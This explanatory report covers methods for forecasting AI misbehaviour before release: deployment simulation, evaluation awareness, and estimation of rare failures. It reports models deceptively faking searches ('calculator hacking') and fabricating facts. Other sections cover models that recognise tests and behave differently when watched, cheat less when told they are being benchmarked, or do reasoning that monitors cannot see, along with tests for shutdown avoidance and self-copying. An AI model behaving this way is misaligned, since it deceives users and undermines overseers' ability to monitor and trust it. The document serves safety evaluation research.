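OpenAI's usual method tests each model on difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared this method with the simulation on harmful content. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

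The methods differed on only five of those cases. Three concerned extremism, where the difficult prompts produced no failures from either the old model or the new one and so gave no prediction. Without these three, the simulation was right in nine of the remaining ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16. The simulation is probably better, but the gap between 92% and 54% makes the result look more decisive than it was.

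The predicted rates were also close to the real ones. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation on a log scale was 0.91 and the typical error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). With an error of that size, the forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 might be 15 or 6.7.

But a high correlation is easy to get here. GPT-5.4's most common misbehaviour was almost 150 times as frequent as its rarest, so any method that identifies the common kinds will get a high correlation. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88, compared with 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used as the forecast.

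Williams and colleagues had named this simple alternative in advance as the one to beat. They scored each forecast p against the K cases found in N real replies by

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

where a lower score is better. The simulation scored better than the old rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The experiment therefore gives no support to the claim that simulating a release predicts misbehaviour better than assuming that nothing will change. The table shows six of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

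| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The score gives most weight to common misbehaviour, so a few categories decide the result. The simulation's main success was predicting that lying about tools would triple, and it would have lost clearly without that category. The failure that hurt its score most was predicting that fabricated facts would fall by half. If that category were left out, the average would have favoured the simulation. A typing error in the registered analysis also gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which produced a p of 0.20. Williams and colleagues corrected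 the error, although this made their own method look worse.

The simulation scored better than the difficult prompts under the same rule (p = 0.047). However, the researchers corrected a mistake in that comparison after seeing the outcomes, and they don't treat the result as confirmation.

They point out that the simulation came closer than the old rates in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the other nine. Splitting the categories this way favours the simulation, since a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor in the first 11. A developer also can't know beforehand which categories will change. Still, developers have good reason to want a simulation even if it is only as accurate as the old rates on average, because always assuming that nothing will change never gives them a warning.

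### The calculator that looked like a search

Calculator hacking is both the strongest evidence for the method and its worst failure. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and nobody had a test for it. Williams and colleagues later found it by running their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so the method would have alerted OpenAI to the behaviour before the real release.

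For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that the rate of calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000. Instead, it rose to 35.2, about three times the earlier rate and about 21 times the forecast. A developer who trusted the simulation would have stopped worrying about calculator hacking just before it increased.

The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. It covered about 700,000 conversations, so a kind that occurred 2.86 times per 100,000 would appear 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If the audit detects everything that occurs at least ten times, it should therefore have found any new misbehaviour at least that common. The evidence for this assumption is weak, because it consists of one fairly frequent behaviour that the audit found in retrospect.

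### Separating two kinds of error

A forecast can go wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the replay differs from the real service. To tell these apart, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's. They then made two comparisons:

- **Outdated conversations:** They compared GPT-5.4's rate on GPT-5.2's conversations with its rate on its own. The model and the replay software are the same, so only the conversations differ.
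- **Replay environment:** They compared GPT-5.4's replayed rate on its own conversations with its real rate. The model and the kind of conversation are the same, so any difference beyond sampling noise comes from the replay.

The ratio of the forecast to the real rate is the product of the two errors. If outdated conversations raise the estimate by a factor of 1.5 and the replay environment halves it, the forecast is 0.75 times the real rate. The forecast looks more accurate than it would with either error alone because the two partly cancel.

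The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the software they used to generate replies differed from the software that serves users, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a company can fix its software more easily than it can predict what people will ask next year.

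The age of the conversations still matters, because misbehaviour rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to get variety, but now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

### When a model recognises a test

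Replaying real conversations can also make a model less likely to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and a model that has it may behave differently from how it would with a user.

Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 judge whether complete transcripts came from tests or real use. GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled as tests involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

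A detector may spot a test that the model didn't notice while answering, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned that it was in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the type of test, compared with 0.018% in real use. On all three of the study's measures of awareness, the rates in simulation were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. But these rates are averages over mostly ordinary conversations, so they give little information about the few in which a model has an opportunity to do something seriously wrong.

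Newer models consider far more often whether they are being evaluated. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its latest findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on December 2, 2026. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The same report describes Google's Gemini 4 Argon writing in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

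Counting such remarks can miss most of a model's awareness that it is being tested. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI had earlier found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Counting remarks alone would have suggested that awareness had fallen sharply, even though the rate of correct identification had risen.

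It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour, or in which direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models that behave well only when watched would be expected to do better. Telling the models they were being tested made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly may therefore fail a test even though it would behave safely in a similar real situation.

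A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found the effect that people usually worry about, in which a model behaves better when told it is being tested. On a task that tempted it to cheat, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line gives a clue to the purpose of the test, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen's. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

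Anthropic examined its models' internal activity and linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that this doesn't show whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much. Replaying real conversations avoids some of this uncertainty because it removes most of the clues that the model is being tested.

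### Simulating the tools

A chat reply usually depends only on the conversation, but a coding agent reads files, runs programs and sends network requests, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. By the time of a replay, the files and websites have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would be dangerous, because it could delete data or leak secrets, which are behaviors the test is meant to detect.

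Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, this simulator writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. They gave it four aids:

- The original run, so that a repeated command gets the original response, including any network failure.
- A copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can safely run commands.
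- A searchable collection of earlier commands and responses.
- Read-only access to network services.

They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to coding agents. A judge built on GPT-5.4 saw a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

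The simulator was also GPT-5.4, and a judge may overlook oddities that it would produce itself. The team had also adjusted the simulator's instructions over eight rounds to fool this kind of judge. A better check is to compare rates of misbehaviour in simulation with the real rates. When the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, the two agreed roughly to within the margin of error, which suggests that the simulated tools were realistic enough for GPT-5.4. The original run helps less when a new model takes a very different approach, because the simulator then has to invent more of the responses.

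### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its makers offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and users agreed to let them publish the anonymised transcripts.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three newer models. The predicted rates of misbehavior were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years out of date, but a regulator could hardly rely on it to choose between two models.

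In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had to allow for errors of up to a factor of 11 in either direction to cover 95% of their WildChat estimates. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. The estimates were worst for the six categories most closely connected with agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, where Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times those in other categories. That is hard to reconcile with the average factor of 3.6 they report for all the misaligned behaviour, so the size of the gap is doubtful. They may have calculated the larger figure without the usual adjustment for very small counts.

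Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled, because the reasoning may be the only place where the uncertainty appears.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, the automated auditor, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. Petri's invented scenarios are meant to reveal rare and serious misbehaviour, while WildChat is full of everyday questions. They don't know whether the rankings agree because everyday failures are a good guide to serious ones or because Petri's overall score also mostly reflects everyday failures.

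### Grading errors, new uses and rare failures

The checks after release use the same graders as the forecasts, so they can't reveal the graders' mistakes. If a grader wrongly flags 20 harmless replies in every 100,000, this raises both the forecast and the later measurement, so the two can agree even though both are too high.

Graders also depend on models writing out their reasoning. For example, an invented fact counts as fabricated only if the reasoning shows that the model was not simply mistaken. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes.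 The previous best was about six minutes. If models can do more without writing out their reasoning, the measured rate of deception could fall simply because graders have less reasoning to check.

Old conversations can't show how people will use abilities that the old model lacked. If a new model can work alone for a whole day, no replayed conversation will cover a task that runs for twenty hours. After incidents with one such long-running model, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built tests from the failures it had observed. Doing better on those tests led to safer behaviour in use, but OpenAI could write them only after the failures had happened.

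The method also cannot measure very rare failures, because they are unlikely to appear in the sample. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. If the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in 2025 had each started only one conversation in a week, that failure would have occurred about 50 times that week. Estimating its rate before release requires methods that oversample dangerous conversations and correct for the oversampling, or that extrapolate from failures common enough to observe.

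## Forecasting language-model failures too rare to observe

If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each use, the chance that it appears at least once in a million uses is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the chance is about 0.1%. By the rule of three, a tester would need about three million tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million.

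A prompt that has produced only safe answers may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance for each prompt in a small test set, then forecast the chance for the riskiest prompt in a much larger set.

### Elicitation probabilities

The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that the model's answer to it shows a particular behaviour. If 3 of 100 sampled answers to a query are harmful, its elicitation probability is about 3%. An ordinary safety test takes one answer per query, so it usually can't distinguish a query with a 1% chance of failure from one with no chance.

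Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to define three measures of risk for n queries:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once. With elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

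Worst-query risk can be far lower than aggregate risk. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the worst-query risk is 0.001% and no query passes the 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

### Extending a straight line

Let pₙ be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries gives rough values for p₁₀₀ and p₁₀₀₀, but it contains no query extreme enough to show p₁₀₀,₀₀₀. To forecast it, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

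ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, so extending a line of scores cannot produce a probability above 100%.

Extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in big samples, shows that under fairly general conditions these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the share of queries above a given score shrinks exponentially as the score rises. If S(ψ) is that share, then for high scores

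ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. By definition, a share 1/n of queries scores above ψₙ, the score that corresponds to pₙ. Therefore

ln(1/n) = −ln n = aψₙ + b, and so ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.

Converting back gives pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

Suppose that p₁₀₀ is 1% and p₁₀₀₀ is 5%. Their scores are −1.53 and −1.10, so each tenfold increase in n adds 0.43 to the score. This is the same as multiplying −ln p by about 0.65:

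| One query in | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61 | 1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 5% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1.95 | 14% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.27 | 28% (forecast) |

The paper's formula for ψₙ has a minus sign before b. This must be a misprint, because the minus sign would change the 14% to 98%.

The same line gives the other two measures. The behaviour frequency for a 50% threshold is about one query in 2.5 million, the point at which the line reaches 50%. To estimate the aggregate risk, a program draws n elicitation probabilities at random, using the measured values for ordinary queries and the line for extreme ones, and combines them.

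### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues tested four Anthropic models, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which saved computing time because they could calculate it without generating any answers.

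When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were that close, and the average error on a log scale corresponded to a factor of about 50. The other 28% of forecasts must therefore have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on the same kind of average, and a developer can't tell beforehand which forecasts these will be.

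The straight-line method still did better than the simpler log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. The log-normal method had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The gap in error was much wider for behaviour frequency, where the straight line was typically off by a factor of six or seven and the log-normal method by at least 2,000.

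The probability of one exact sentence doesn't account for other wordings that give the same harmful information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in total, and counted those containing a keyword that indicated harmful information. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of only about 1.5, but these probabilities were larger than those of exact sentences, which left less room for huge errors.

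The method was also tested on ordinary assistants, using 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. Multiple-choice questions tested whether the model would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. When no instructions in the test had pushed the probability of the bad choice above 50%, the straight line's forecasts of the highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average. The bell curve's forecasts were off by 18 points, so the straight line was only slightly more accurate.

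### Ten points and one distribution

The forecast line depends on only the ten highest scores in the test, so small chance differences in those scores can change the forecast a lot. In the example above, if p₁₀₀₀ had been 3% instead of 5%, the forecast for one query in 100,000 would have fallen from 28% to 13%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In a test of 100 queries, the ten highest scores may also not be extreme enough to follow the Gumbel pattern, because they make up a tenth of all the scores.

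The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries the model receives after release. Attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail, and people find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues did not test such changes. Their simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times as large as the tests, while a real one could be millions of times larger.

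A forecast can fail even if the distribution of queries stays the same. Suppose one query in 5,000 is of an unusual type that has a 90% chance of causing a failure. A test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing none of these, in which case the forecast will reflect only ordinary queries. But 100,000 queries in use will include about 20 of the unusual type.

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* analyses the forecasting error mathematically and also finds that the method normally tends to overestimate risk, which fits the 34% figure. The method can underestimate risk if the test misses a rare type of query that often causes failures. A retitled version, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), fine-tunes the model so that its highest risk scores lie closer to the forecast line. Making safe queries riskier could also achieve this, so the training changes a score only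 when the change would lower the risk.

### Reaching a failure in stages

Jones and colleagues need an elicitation probability for every test query, and sampling thousands of answers to each query takes a lot of compute. Importance sampling can reduce the number of answers needed. The tester samples from a modified model that gives harmful answers more often, then recovers the original model's failure rate by weighting each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. The tester can calculate these weights because a language model assigns an exact probability to every answer it can give. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) modifies the model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers.

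Another option is multilevel splitting, the staged search that Webb and colleagues used on randomly altered images. This is harder to do with text because a word can't change by a small amount. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) therefore uses activations, the lists of numbers inside the model that it uses to calculate the next token.

One method estimates how often a model's top choice for the next token is one particular rare token. It starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs and scores each by how close the rare token is to being the top choice. At each stage, it keeps the best 40%, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves the copies at random in up to 900 small steps, rejecting any step that drops a copy below the cutoff score for that 40%. Each stage multiplies the estimate by about 0.4, so an event with a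 probability of one in a billion takes about 23 stages.

Parulekar and Liu tested this on tiny models with one, two or four layers, using inputs made of unrelated tokens. Each estimate took 300 to 400 times as long as one from QLD, the main competing method. QLD splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different activations as if they were independent, which gives it many more cases to count.

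Splitting's estimates were closer to the truth on average than QLD's, but some were at least 1,000 times too low. The random steps follow an assumed distribution of activations, and if that distribution makes extreme values too rare, the search rarely reaches the failures. On the most difficult inputs, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low with an ordinary bell curve, compared with 8% with the heavier-tailed curve the researchers chose. This check covered only 12 tokens. The search can also find activations that no real text would produce.

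*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents RARETRAP, which also works in stages of increasing severity. It is designed for models whose internal activity the tester can't see.

### Scoring estimates of tiny probabilities

Squared error is unsuitable for comparing these methods because it favors underestimates when probabilities are tiny. If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate of zero has a squared error of 1 × 10⁻¹², while an estimate of one in 100,000 has a squared error of 81 × 10⁻¹². A method that finds no risk would therefore look 81 times better than one that overestimates the risk tenfold. Comparing the logarithms of the true and estimated probabilities solves this problem, but it gives an estimate of zero an infinite error, and methods that search for rare inputs often return zero.

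Parulekar and Liu propose a scoring rule that stays finite. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the loss is

q^(α−2) × ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to p.

The integral adds up the error between the truth and the estimate, giving more weight to smaller probabilities. The factor in front makes a tenfold error count about the same whether the event is one in 100,000 or one in a billion. A small ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how much more the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates.

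With α = 1.5 and ε = 0, the loss depends only on the ratio r = p/q:

loss = 2(√r + 1/√r − 2).

This gives a penalty of 2.96 for a tenfold error in either direction. With α = 2, the penalty is 1.40 for a tenfold overestimate and 6.70 for a tenfold underestimate. With α = 1.5 and the paper's ε of 3.5 × 10⁻¹², the penalty for an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-million event is about 1,065.

The rule is proper, meaning that a tester who knows the true probability can't get a better score by reporting a different one. But when two methods are both inaccurate, the choice of α can determine which one scores better. The table gives the average loss, where lower is better.

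| Model | Splitting, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 2 | QLD, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 17.3 | 67.3 | 670 | 7.9 |
| Two layers | 50.8 | 53.7 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| Four layers | 27.6 | 47.0 | 4,547 | 857 |

QLD tends to overestimate, which is penalized only lightly at α = 2. Splitting occasionally underestimates by a huge factor, and one type of input accounts for most of its total of 20,500. Testers should therefore choose α before they see the results. Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.5 for a neutral comparison and 3 to 6 for an audit of catastrophic risks.

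The true probabilities in this comparison are also estimates. They come from 4.3 billion random inputs, so a one-in-a-billion event should appear only about four times, which gives its estimated probability a typical error of 48%. When the researchers left out the least reliable cases, splitting no longer beat QLD on every model at α = 1.5.

### Weighted Ensemble sampling

Splitting can also work on text while the model is still writing it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from physics to follow many unfinished answers to one prompt. At regular checkpoints, a program groups similar answers and gives each group about the same number of continuations. It adjusts the continuations' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

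Suppose there are 100 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.01. At a checkpoint, 98 look harmless and two seem to be heading towards a failure. The program randomly keeps 50 of the harmless-looking answers, with a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196 each, and makes 50 copies from the other two, with a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004 each. The model then continues all 100 separately. Each of the 50 copies that ends in a failure adds 0.0004 to the estimated failure rate.

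The estimate is right on average however the program groups the answers, because the model itself writes every word and the weights correct for the copying. Bad groups only make the estimate less precise. Early in an answer, the program groups by the model's internal activity, which can show where the text is heading before any harmful words appear. Later, it groups by a score for how harmful the text already is.

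The main test measured how often a small story-writing model produced a toxic story from a harmless opening. Direct sampling of about a million stories gave a rate of 1.24 in 100,000. Over 40 runs of 14,336 stories each, one version of Weighted Ensemble averaged 1.25 in 100,000. The direct rate is based on only about 13 toxic stories and could easily be off by a quarter, so the 1% difference doesn't show that the method is accurate to 1%. Estimates from single runs also varied by more than the rate itself.

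At best, Weighted Ensemble was as precise as direct sampling would be with 2.16 times as many stories. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports savings of 10 to 20 times for importance sampling, which measured a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. In Liu and colleagues' test, however, importance sampling gave more variable estimates than direct sampling would have. The savings evidently depend on the model and the task.

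Liu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests, with 1,024 answers per run. In two of the three categories reported in the main results, the true rates were 2.6% and 3.8%, and the average estimates were 14% and 16% too low. Direct sampling with the same number of answers would typically be off by 16% to 19%, so these results show little advantage over it.

The method is more useful when the definition of a failure changes. After one experiment, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold, which made failures about 6.6 times as common, and estimated the new failure rate from the same stories. The versions that grouped stories by the model's internal activity were off by about 1% to 2%. Two methods that had steered the model towards the original failures gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had rarely produced the stories that counted as failures only under the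 new threshold.

Without access to the model's internal activity, the program has to group answers by their harmfulness score alone. In the toxic-story test, this made Weighted Ensemble less efficient than direct sampling.

### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Safety fine-tuning makes a failure rarer, and therefore harder to measure. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the change made by fine-tuning to bring the failure back. Their method, ALE, compares the token probabilities of the original model, M, with those of the fine-tuned model, N, and creates an amplified model:

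ln p_α = ln p_M + α(ln p_M − ln p_N) + constant.

Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, setting it to 0 gives the original, and positive values exaggerate the difference between them. For example, suppose the original model chooses an unsafe token 1% of the time and the fine-tuned model chooses it 0.1% of the time. If the only alternative is a safe token, the unsafe token's probability is about 9% at α = 1 and 51% at α = 2.

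The method has three steps:

1. **Amplify:** Create models with increasing values of α.
2. **Locate:** Sample answers from each, without checking them for failures, and measure how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original's. The change levels off once nearly every answer fails. The program chooses a value of α before that point, where failures are common but still increasing steadily.
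3. **Estimate:** Check 1,024 answers at that value and count the failures. Then extend a straight line on a log scale back to the original and fine-tuned models.

One set of answers is enough to find the slope of the line. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the failing answers, so its relative rate of change is the average of the relative rates of change of those probabilities, weighted by how likely each answer is. The program can calculate the relative rate of change for each failing answer from the token probabilities.

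In the main example, the model had to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through timing. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers (12.1%) failed. If the slope were 1.6, the estimated failure rate for the fine-tuned model, 5.5 units of α away, would be 12.1% × e^(−5.5 × 1.6), or about 1.8 in 100,000. An error of 0.1 in the slope would change the estimate by a factor of 1.7.

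Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE's estimates with direct measurements for 41 failure rates, the lowest a few in 100,000. The estimates were within a factor of three of the measured rates in 37 cases, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. For each set of 1,024 checked answers, ALE also needed an average of about 1,700 to 2,600 unchecked ones. Direct sampling of both models in the main example took a few hundred thousand checked answers.

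Importance sampling on the same answers doesn't require the line to be straight, but the amplified model must produce the same kinds of failure as the fine-tuned one. On one programming task, Reichherzer and colleagues used an earlier and a later version of one fine-tuned model as M and N. The amplified model produced none of the later version's failures, and importance sampling gave an estimate 77 times too low, while ALE's was only 31% too high. The amplified model produced most of the earlier version's failures, and for that version importance sampling was off by a third and ALE by a factor of five. A tester can't tell whether the amplified model reproduces the relevant failures without the direct measurement that these methods are meant to replace.

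An earlier method, from Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also moves between a model and a less safe version, but it needs checked answers at several points to fit the line. ALE needs the full token probabilities of both models, so outsiders can use it only on models with downloadable parameters. All the evidence comes from one such model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code.

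### From one prompt to many

Weighted Ensemble and ALE estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt, while Jones and colleagues forecast how the risk grows with the number of prompts. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, suggest combining the two approaches. Their own method repeatedly cuts off an answer at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and favours versions closer to the rare behaviour. They used it to study how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read.

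More precise estimates for each prompt would make the ten points on the forecast line more reliable and make it practical to include prompts whose elicitation probability is too low to measure with 100 or 500 answers. But they can't reveal a type of prompt missing from the test.
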